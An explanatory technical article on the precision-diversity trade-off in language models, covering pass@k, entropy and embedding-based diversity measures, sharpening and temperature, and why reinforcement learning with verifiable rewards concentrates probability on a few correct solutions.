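# The precision-diversity trade-off in language models and whether it depends on model scale

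## What do precision and diversity mean for a language model, and how are they measured?

The precision-diversity trade-off is the tendency of a language model's outputs to become more alike as training makes them more often correct. Precision is how often a single output is correct or acceptable. Diversity is how much the outputs differ when the model answers the same prompt many times. A user who asks for a sum needs only precision, while one who asks for ten plot ideas also needs diversity. Researchers also ask whether the trade-off changes or reverses with a model's scale, which is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. An "8B" model has about eight billion of them. The answer can depend on the measure used, because measures of diversity often disagree and several also change with accuracy.

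### A model as a distribution over outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. So for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the complete texts it could write, and each run draws one sample from that distribution.

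A setting called temperature (T) controls how often the model samples less likely tokens. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Temperature changes the diversity of the samples without changing the model, so comparisons of diversity mean little unless the samples came from the same settings.

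A base model has gone through pre-training only, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. (Papers sometimes write "base" for whatever model an experiment began with, even one that already had post-training. "Starting model" is safer for those.)

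Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most relevant kind of post-training here. The model samples answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running tests on code. A correct answer typically gets a reward of one and a wrong answer zero, and the update makes rewarded outputs more probable. In GRPO, the common algorithm for RLVR, the model samples a group of answers to the same prompt and each is scored against the others, so a group that is all right or all wrong gives no training signal. The usual reward has no term for variety, so a correct answer gets the same reward however often the model has produced it before.

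### Precision and pass@k

On tasks with checkable answers, precision is pass@1, the probability that one sampled output is correct. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator. Sample n outputs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

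pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k outputs picked from the n are all wrong. With ten samples, three of them correct, pass@1 is 0.3. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick five outputs and 21 ways to pick five wrong ones, which gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that it is a biased estimate.) A benchmark score is the average over problems.

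Chen and colleagues' code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also rose with the number of samples, from 0.2 for pass@1 to 0.8 for pass@100 in a version with 679 million parameters.

Pass@k at large k is only partly a measure of diversity, though people read it as one, and this last result makes that reading natural. If p is the true probability of a correct output on a problem, then pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that this expression does not depend on how the correct probability is divided among different solutions. A model with one way of solving the problem and a model with twenty get the same score if they are right equally often.

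Pass@k depends on how success is spread across problems. Suppose one model always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the other half, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@8 of 0.5 and the second has a pass@8 of 0.996. Coverage is the set of problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. A model can lose coverage while its pass@1 improves. It then solves fewer problems within that number of samples, but this loss may be unrelated to how many ways it can solve any one problem.

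### Entropy, wording and meaning

Entropy is the usual measure of spread in a probability distribution. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and log m when m options are equally likely. Applying it to a language model requires specifying what the options are.

Token entropy measures uncertainty over the next token, averaged over all the steps of the generated text. Answer entropy ignores the working and is computed from the frequencies of the final answers across many samples. The two can move in opposite directions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, drew 32 responses per question from several models before and after RLVR. In one of them, ProRL, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Token entropy also rose, from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30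 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same divergence. Greater uncertainty over the next word or step need not produce more varied final answers, so a report that entropy rose is hard to interpret unless it specifies which entropy was measured.

Answer entropy is also flawed because it counts wrong answers. On a question with one right answer, a model that goes from 50% correct to 95% correct will normally lose answer entropy, though it has lost nothing useful. Rath and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared GRPO with a simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers. GRPO cut the number of unique answers per problem by 1.30, whereas the simpler method raised it by about half an answer. When they compared only wrong answers, in equal numbers, the two methods differed by less than 3%, so most of the original gap came from differences in accuracy.

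Measures of wording are older and require less computation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Longer outputs repeat more n-grams, which lowers the score unless researchers correct for length. Rath and colleagues cut every correct solution to the same number of words and still found that distinct-3 was 14% lower for GRPO's correct solutions.

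A larger problem is that n-grams measure only how a text is phrased. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates form diversity (how to say it) from content diversity (what to say). "I feel fine" and "I feel very well" differ only in form. It is easy to vary the form while keeping the content the same, and almost impossible to do the reverse, so a rise in distinct n-grams is weak evidence of new ideas. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that in the Olmo 3 models, variety of wording could hold steady or rise while variety of meaning fell.

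Researchers measure diversity of meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The standard measure is the mean distance between all pairs of outputs, but it is a rather poor one according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). They tested 21 embedding measures on collections of points and texts, varying the number of categories present (variety), how evenly the items fell across them (balance) and how far apart the categories were (disparity). Several alternatives did better than mean pairwise distance on all three.

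Embeddings mislead most plainly in mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct solutions used the same underlying approach, and compared their judgements with n-gram and embedding distances. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever the approach, such as the restated conditions and the layout of the answer, and this obscures the part that differs. Trivial local edits, such as changing *y = mx + b* to *mx − y + b = 0*, were also enough to move two solutions with the same approach further apart than two solutions with different approaches.

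The Vendi score is meant to express the diversity of a set of outputs as an effective number of distinct outputs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows the idea from ecology, where the "effective number of species" is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity as the actual population. To compute the score for n outputs, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair (1 for identical, 0 for wholly unlike), divides it by n, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two outputs, the score is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are wholly unlike, and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, which gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25.

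The Vendi score's advantage over average distance appears when there are many kinds of output. With two, four and eight equally common and wholly unlike kinds, average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. But the score depends on the chosen similarity function, so if that function is an embedding distance with the problem Lee and colleagues describe, the score has the same problem. Friedman and Dieng also say that users need a separate measure of quality. The same is true for every measure above when it is computed over all outputs, good and bad, because, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes, a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content.

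### Diversity among correct outputs

One way to avoid the quality problem is to discard the wrong outputs and measure how much the correct ones differ. This requires a rule for when two correct outputs count as the same solution. A solution mode is a set of correct outputs that the rule counts as the same. For example, a mode could be each valid colouring of a map, or each different calculation that reaches the target in an arithmetic puzzle.

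d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, who built a benchmark called ModeBench in which the checking program identifies the mode, proposed the measure that this makes possible. Let q be each mode's share of the correct outputs. Correct-mode diversity is

1 − Σ q²,

the probability that two correct outputs, drawn independently, belong to different modes. (Their own name for it is pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD.) It is zero if every correct output uses one mode, and 1 − 1/m if the correct outputs divide evenly among m modes. In a sample one simply counts pairs. If six of eight correct outputs share one mode and two share another, then 12 of the 28 possible pairs differ, and the estimate is 0.43.

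Counting the distinct correct solutions in, say, eight samples seems simpler, but the count grows with accuracy, so it doesn't measure diversity alone. In a made-up problem with four solution modes, a model is right 20% of the time before training, and its correct outputs are split equally among the modes. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but 85% of its correct outputs use one mode and 5% use each of the others.

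| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.83 | more than 0.99 |
| Expected distinct correct modes in 8 samples | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Correct-mode diversity | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Effective number of modes, 1/Σq² | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The third row is the sum, over the modes, of the chance that each appears at least once in eight samples, 1 − (1 − Pq)⁸, where P is pass@1. Before training, eight samples contain fewer than two correct outputs on average, so several modes can rarely appear. After training, they contain about seven. Most of these repeat the most common mode, but other modes appear often enough to raise the count. Reporting only the first three rows would suggest that training had improved everything, but the share of random pairs of correct outputs that differ fell from three quarters to about a quarter.

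The example also shows that correct-mode diversity can fall without any mode disappearing. Each of the three minority modes had a 5% chance per sample before training and has a 4.5% chance after it, and 64 samples from either model would include an average of more than 3.8 of the four modes. The measure tracks concentration, which d'Aliberti and colleagues distinguish from the extinction of alternatives.

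Something similar happens in real training. Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort 16 correct solutions per problem by approach, then counted the approaches. The sorting agreed with human labels 85% of the time. Fixing the number of correct solutions keeps accuracy from inflating the count. After GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79. The accuracy and diversity figures come from different sets of problems, so they describe the model as a whole rather than how both measures changed on the same questions.

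Correct-mode diversity is the cleanest of these measures where it applies, but it needs at least two correct outputs. It is therefore undefined on problems the model hardly ever solves, and a comparison before and after training may average over different sets of problems. It also depends on how a mode is defined, and there is no agreed definition for short stories.

### Novelty and creativity

Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from each other, while novelty is how much an output differs from something outside that set, such as known text or existing solutions. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a framework for testing creativity, treats the two separately because a model can give many different responses that are all unoriginal, or give the same novel response every time. Creativity also requires quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) follows a standard definition in psychology, under which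 a response is creative when it is both good and different from a reference set.

The names of published measures do not reliably show which of these properties they measure. *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts the distinct classes among a model's own outputs, which is diversity in the sense used here. *Creative Priming* requires only that a response be new to the model, which can be checked against a record of the model's past behaviour, so its "originality" is also close to diversity. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measures novelty as the distance from a response to the nearest reference response, and treats quality, diversity and novelty as separate objectives.

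Other work uses unfamiliar n-grams as a proxy for creativity, which can be misleading. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers and found that n-gram novelty correlated with judged creativity. But about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. A finding that larger models are "more creative" could therefore mean that they produce rarer phrases, better stories or more varied stories, and these need not change together as models grow.

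Psychologists make a related distinction between convergent thinking, which is working towards the one best answer to a problem, and divergent thinking, which is producing many different ideas in response to an open question.

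## Why does concentrating probability on likely outputs reduce diversity?

Sharpening a language model means moving probability towards outputs that are already likely. How much an output's probability changes depends only on how likely it was, not on whether it is correct. If the likely outputs tend to be correct, accuracy rises, but the most likely correct solution also becomes more likely relative to the other correct solutions.

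### The power distribution

The usual mathematical form of sharpening is the power distribution. It raises the probability p(x) of every complete output x to a power α and rescales the results:

p(x)^α / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible outputs. Setting α to 1 changes nothing. Values above 1 sharpen the distribution, and values between 0 and 1 flatten it, so that unlikely outputs become more common. (Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, use both directions, sharpening for reasoning and flattening for creative writing.)

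If one output is r times as likely as another, raising their probabilities to the power α makes it r^α times as likely, because Z cancels in the ratio. At α = 2, an advantage of 6 to 1 becomes 36 to 1. The ranking of outputs never changes, and two equally likely outputs stay equally likely. As α grows without limit, the probability of every output except the most likely one (or ones, if several tie) approaches zero.

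Suppose a problem has three correct solutions with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and ten wrong answers with probability 0.05 each. Accuracy is 0.50, and correct-mode diversity, the probability that two correct outputs are different solutions, is 0.54. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025 for the correct solutions and 0.0025 for each wrong answer. Dividing by the total, 0.14, gives the correct solutions new probabilities of 0.643, 0.161 and 0.018. Accuracy rises to 0.82, and correct-mode diversity falls to 0.35.

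Accuracy rose because the errors were spread over ten answers. Together these were as likely as the three correct solutions, but each was unlikely on its own, and the power applies to each output's probability separately. The third correct solution was as unlikely as any one wrong answer, so its probability shrank by the same amount.

The loss of diversity also requires the correct solutions to have unequal probabilities. If each of the three had started at one sixth, squaring would have raised accuracy to 0.77 and left correct-mode diversity at 0.67. Real models will rarely divide probability so evenly among correct solutions.

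### Filtering out the errors instead

If a program can recognise correct outputs, we can instead delete the wrong ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the resulting distribution as the ideal target for training on checkable problems. In the example, the probabilities of the correct solutions become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Accuracy rises to 1, and correct-mode diversity stays at 0.54 because the correct solutions keep their proportions.

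| Change | Accuracy | Correct-mode diversity | Chance that any two outputs differ | Probability of the rarest correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten, α = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.066 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.050 |
| Sharpen, α = 2 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.018 |
| Sharpen, α = 4 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.0007 |
| Filter | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.100 |

So precision can increase without reducing diversity among correct answers. This is easy to miss if the diversity measure also counts wrong outputs, as the one in the fourth column does. By that measure, filtering looks slightly worse than squaring (0.54 against 0.56), even though filtering doubled the probability of the rarest correct solution and squaring cut it by almost two thirds.

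Flattening the distribution raises both kinds of diversity, but it also makes errors more likely again, and accuracy drops to 0.34. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness during training, similarly lowers correctness. Its remedy is based on the observation that only diversity among correct outputs matters.

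Kruszewski and colleagues note that, among all distributions that are always correct, the filtered one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. This divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of log(new probability / old probability). In the example, every surviving probability doubles, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. Putting all the probability on the most likely solution would be equally accurate, but the divergence would be log(1/0.30), or 1.20.

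Filtering requires a checker, which many tasks lack. Where one exists, a user can sample until an output passes. This takes an average of two attempts in the example, but would take a thousand if the model were right once in a thousand attempts. A model can also be trained to approximate the filtered distribution, but it may lose diversity that exact filtering would have kept.

### When the favoured answer is wrong

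If the ten wrong answers are merged into one with probability 0.50, accuracy before any change is still 0.50, but the most likely output is now an error. Squaring the probabilities gives the error a weight of 0.25 and the three correct solutions a combined weight of 0.115, so accuracy falls to 0.32. At α = 4 it falls to 0.12. Correct-mode diversity drops exactly as it did before. Sharpening therefore reduces both accuracy and diversity in this case, because it improves accuracy only where the favoured answers are right. Filtering still gives an accuracy of 1 and a correct-mode diversity of 0.54.

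*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning without known answers, where the reward comes from the model's own confidence or from a majority vote among its outputs. It proves that, with a majority-vote reward, the model converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. In the limit, training has the same effect as filtering outputs by majority vote instead of with a checker. Outputs that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of all others falls to zero.

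They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. But when the researchers trained on six problems where the highest-reward output was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one problem can also change its answers to others.

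The effect of sharpening also depends on what counts as one output. Suppose that the ten wrong outputs are different derivations of the same wrong answer, and that the three correct solutions also agree on their final answer. Sharpening whole outputs treats each derivation separately, and accuracy rises to 0.82. A majority vote sharpens the distribution over final answers instead. It adds together the probabilities of outputs that share an answer, so the two answers tie at 0.50 each, and a slight lean towards the wrong one would send accuracy to zero. Either procedure can be safer, depending on how the errors are spread.

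### Lowering the temperature is not whole-output sharpening

Sampling at temperature 1/α takes little compute, but it does not sample from the power distribution. Both methods raise each next-token probability to the power α, because an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities. They differ because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, before the rest of the text is generated, rather than once over all complete outputs.

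Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. The model therefore has four possible complete outputs, one with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.2 each.

| | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| First token B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
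| Each complete output starting with B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Chance that two outputs differ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Suppose token A leads to one text with probability 0.4, token B leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each, and the exponent α is 2. Temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36, so B gains. The power distribution gives A the same weight but gives B only 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12, so A gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) states the general rule. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all a token's completions and then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each probability to the power α before adding them. The power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very likely texts over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

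*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the token-by-token method "myopic" and points out that it may miss the most likely complete output even at a temperature near zero. In the table's example, it would then always choose B, although the most likely output begins with A. Token-by-token temperature and the power distribution often differ only in degree. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), temperature lowers the probability of the less likely first token to 0.31, and the power distribution lowers it to 0.21.

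In the last row of the table, however, lowering the temperature made the outputs *more* varied, because it moved probability towards the token with more continuations. At temperatures close enough to zero this reverses, since A disappears. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another toy model, whose entropy falls, then rises, then falls again as the sharpening gets stronger. Scaling the whole distribution would always move entropy in one direction. Low temperature usually makes outputs more alike, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

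### Sharpening real language models

Sampling exactly from the power distribution is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly revising a draft. Each revision rewrites the text from a random point onward, then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each version is under the original model. This method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

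They tested it with α = 4 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 500 competition problems. Ordinary sampling solved 49.6% of them, low-temperature sampling 69.0%, their method 74.8%, and a version of the model trained with GRPO 78.5%. Lowering the temperature gave most of their method's gain over ordinary sampling. More surprisingly, their method beat GRPO on pass@k at every k above 1 and matched the original model at large k. This is hard to reconcile with the worked example, where α = 4 leaves little probability for anything but the most likely solution.

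This is probably because the method never reached the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that this sampler and two later ones mostly search for high-probability texts, and that the strength of the search hardly depends on α. Picking the most likely of several low-temperature samples recovered much of the benefit. They then trained models to match the power distribution directly, and these came much closer to it. They plotted pass@k for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it fell as α rose, as expected from the theory.

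The one exception was α = 1.5, where pass@k at large k was higher than in the starting model. Talwar and colleagues interpret this as mild sharpening bringing out solutions the model could already produce but rarely did. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, since pass@k on a problem depends only on accuracy there. Sharpening raises pass@k where the errors are scattered and lowers it where one error dominates. In the merged example, going from α = 1 to α = 4 cuts pass@8 from 0.996 to 0.64. The average over a benchmark can therefore rise or fall, depending on the mixture of problems. But a rise in pass@k does not show that mild sharpening preserves correct-mode diversity.

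The accuracy gains from faithful sharpening were also uneven. On the same competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.1% with ordinary sampling, 75.4% with low temperature and 78.4% after the training. The weaker Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% after the training, below the 46.6% it reached with one of the approximate samplers. The training failed on the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, because the model collapsed into very short outputs.

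That collapse follows from the definition of an output's probability. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer texts are less likely whatever their quality. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token output is 194 times as likely as a 100-token one, and squaring the probabilities raises that ratio to nearly 38,000. Probability is a poor measure of quality when lengths differ this much. The approximate samplers avoided the collapse only because they did not sample accurately from their target distribution.

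### Why raising the temperature often fails to restore coverage

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) examined whether raising the temperature can restore the diversity lost at low temperatures. It used two measures that compare the model's distribution Q with a reference distribution P, such as that of human-written stories. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under P, and recall is the share of P that the model covers. Unlike entropy, recall counts only variety that is found in P.

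The simplest definitions ask only whether a text has non-zero probability. Temperature never changes that, so the researchers use graded versions with a weight λ:

precision = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), and recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ).

When λ is large, the first sum is close to the total probability the model gives to plausible texts. When λ is small, the second sum falls below one only if the model gives some plausible text far less probability than the reference does.

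Their theorem puts a ceiling on precision at temperature t:

(number of plausible texts / V^L) × e^(ZL/t),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L is the length of the text and Z, here, is the largest gap between the scores that the model assigns to any two candidate tokens. The ceiling on recall is the same expression divided by λ. The proof is short. At temperature t no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V, so no text of L tokens can exceed that number to the power L, and multiplying by the number of plausible texts gives the bound. As t rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1. What remains is the fraction of all possible token sequences that make acceptable text, which is minute.

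This result applies to very high temperatures. If 1% of tokens are acceptable at each step and the largest score gap is 20, the upper limit on precision does not drop below 1 until the temperature passes 4.3, far above what anyone uses. The paper's case against more ordinary temperatures relies on a simplified model in which Q matches P except at two positions. At one position, Q gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens, and at the other it gives a little probability to unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature corrects the first error but worsens the second. Under mild conditions, recall rises to a peak as the temperature increases, then falls below its starting value.

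The second fault grows quickly because there are so many unacceptable tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, 10 acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability and 990 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1%. The acceptable tokens' share falls to 82% at temperature 1.5 and 50% at temperature 2. Over 20 such steps, the chance of making no mistake is 82% at temperature 1 but about 2% at temperature 1.5, so the added variety is mostly errors.

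Verine and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2 for Llama 3.1 models on programming problems. Lowering it raised precision in all but one of the models and always lowered recall. Raising it increased recall little or not at all before recall declined, and story writing showed the same pattern. For the programs, they defined recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, which is rather awkward because a model that solved every problem at the first attempt would score zero. Modest increases from a low temperature could still help, as with Codex, whose best temperature rose with the number of samples but stayed below 1.

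They propose training for recall first and then lowering the temperature to regain precision. Standard training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token of the example text. The new losses give this penalty more weight on text to which the model assigns low probability. One of them, c-Div, multiplies the penalty by the token's probability raised to a negative power. With a power of −0.4, for example, the penalty is multiplied by 6.3 for a token with probability 0.01 but only by 1.3 for one with probability 0.5. Another, λ-PR, ignores tokens to which the model already assigns enough probability.

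For stories, the best result came from a 1-billion-parameter model, Olmo-1B, where λ-PR raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged (81.3% against 81.4%). In other cases, precision fell more. In an 8-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9% while precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. Lowering the temperature after training recovered some precision. On simple programming tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with c-Div and sampled at temperature 0.8 had a precision of 8.7%, against 6.7% for standard training at temperature 1, with recall at 49% for both. These gains are small, and the researchers found training less stable with the new losses than with the standard one.

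## Why does reinforcement learning narrow outputs when the reward does not ask for it?

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward can concentrate probability on a few correct solutions, even though the reward scores all correct solutions equally. This happens mainly because updates increase the probability of already likely solutions more than that of unlikely ones, and rare solutions are often not sampled at all.

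### One GRPO step

A GRPO step begins with a batch of problems. The model writes a group of answers to each, often eight, and a program checks them. The algorithm then turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

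The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. Most versions limit this change. For example, once a rewarded token's probability has risen by 20%, the update stops raising it further for that batch. Some versions also subtract a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The model then samples new answers from its updated distribution, so each update affects which answers the next one can reinforce.

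### What the reward leaves open

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward does not favor one correct solution over another. The expected reward on a problem is the total probability of correct answers. If a model gives only correct answers, that total is 1 and cannot rise further, whether the model always writes the same solution or spreads its answers evenly over all the correct ones. Every such distribution is a stationary point, meaning that the reward does not push the model away from it.

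A KL penalty breaks the tie. The quantity to maximise is then the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, and its only maximum is

π\*(y) = π_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_base(y) is the starting probability of output y, r(y) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the derivation. The objective is strictly concave, so setting its derivative to zero finds the single best distribution.)

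With a right-or-wrong reward, this formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. In the earlier example, the correct solutions have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and ten wrong answers have 0.05 each. With β = 0.5, the correct solutions rise to 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09, so accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.88 while correct-mode diversity stays at 0.54. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the distribution that a perfect filter would give. If training reached this optimum exactly, it would therefore raise precision without reducing diversity among correct solutions.

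### Likely solutions get a larger push

Training moves towards higher reward in small steps, and the route it takes is not neutral. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results. Suppose, as most of the proofs here do, that each complete output has its own logit. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of output i is then

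p_i × (r_i − mean reward),

where p_i is the output's current probability. In the example the mean reward is 0.5, so the correct solution at 0.30 gets a push of 0.15, the one at 0.15 gets 0.075 and the one at 0.05 gets 0.025. All three have the same reward, but the first gets six times the push of the third.

The third solution loses probability at the first update, even though it is correct. For a step of size one, its logit rises by 0.025, but the average rise across all logits, weighted by probability, is 0.045. Softmax probabilities depend on how each logit compares with the others, so a solution loses probability when its logit rises by less than this average.

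Following this gradient in very small steps gives the path below.

| Accuracy | First correct solution | Second | Third | Correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (start) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The gradient path narrows outputs more than whole-output sharpening does. At an accuracy of 0.82, its diversity is about 0.29, compared with 0.35 for sharpening.

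Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) give a general result in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. If p_i is the probability of output i and a_i is its reward minus the mean reward, the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. When two outputs have equal rewards above the mean, the more likely one therefore gains probability relative to the other, and the wider gap then favors it further. This happens even without sampling noise and with sufficient exploration.

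They describe the resulting divergence as exponential, which is too strong for a right-or-wrong reward. The advantage of a correct output is one minus the accuracy, so the updates that reinforce correct outputs get smaller as the model improves. A run that stops at 90% accuracy stops well short of complete collapse. But they are right about the direction of the effect, and in the idealised model the favoured output's probability approaches 1.

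Their experiment on a small grid shows the same tendency in a trained agent. The two-dimensional version had four regions with the same high reward. The agent trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even though the training included a bonus for randomness.

The reverse happens to wrong answers. A likely error has a larger p_i and a negative advantage, so the update lowers its probability the most. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* notes that, as a result, the distribution over errors becomes flatter while the distribution over correct answers becomes more uneven.

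### Rare solutions are often missing from the sample

The calculation above used exact probabilities, but GRPO uses only a few samples. In a group of eight, a solution with probability 0.30 appears at least once 94% of the time. A solution with probability 0.05 appears 34% of the time, and one with probability 0.016, the third solution's probability when accuracy reached 90%, appears only 12% of the time. A solution that doesn't appear gets no direct update, and it usually loses probability because others gain it. Lochab and colleagues consider solutions at risk of being lost when their probability is well below 1/K, where K is the group size.

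Random sampling can also make one correct output dominate when several start out equally likely. In one experiment, a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, was trained for 300 updates, five times from each starting point. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in every run, and the entropy over the correct outputs fell to 16% of its maximum. With a starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output dominated every time, and entropy fell to 32% of its maximum. When all three started equal, one output still came to dominate in every run, but chance determined which one. The first output dominated in three runs and the other two in one run each.

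They call the loss irreversible once a solution's probability falls far enough, but in practice it is more a matter of how long the solution takes to reappear. A correct solution with probability 0.001 appears in about one of every 125 groups of eight answers, and training then reinforces it unless the whole group is correct. But few training runs return to the same problem 125 times. In their experiments on real language models, training went through 10,000 problems twice with eight answers each time, for a total of 16 answers per problem.

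With only sixteen answers per problem, a feedback loop on a single problem has little chance to develop. If the same mechanism narrows real models, it must work mostly across problems, through shared parameters. For example, rewarding algebraic solutions to many problems could make a model more likely to use algebra on the next one, and less likely to use geometric arguments that would also have worked. This is plausible, and Lochab and colleagues define their "solutions" as groups of outputs with the same reasoning strategy, but proofs that give every output its own logit don't cover this effect across problems.

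### Selection bias and reinforcement bias

*Differential Smoothing* uses different assumptions to reach a similar conclusion about sampling. It ignores the path of training and assumes that the model reaches the KL-regularised optimum exactly, but that the rewards are imperfect. Training samples outputs from the starting model, and a program gives the correct ones a reward of one. Every other output counts as zero, including correct solutions that were not sampled.

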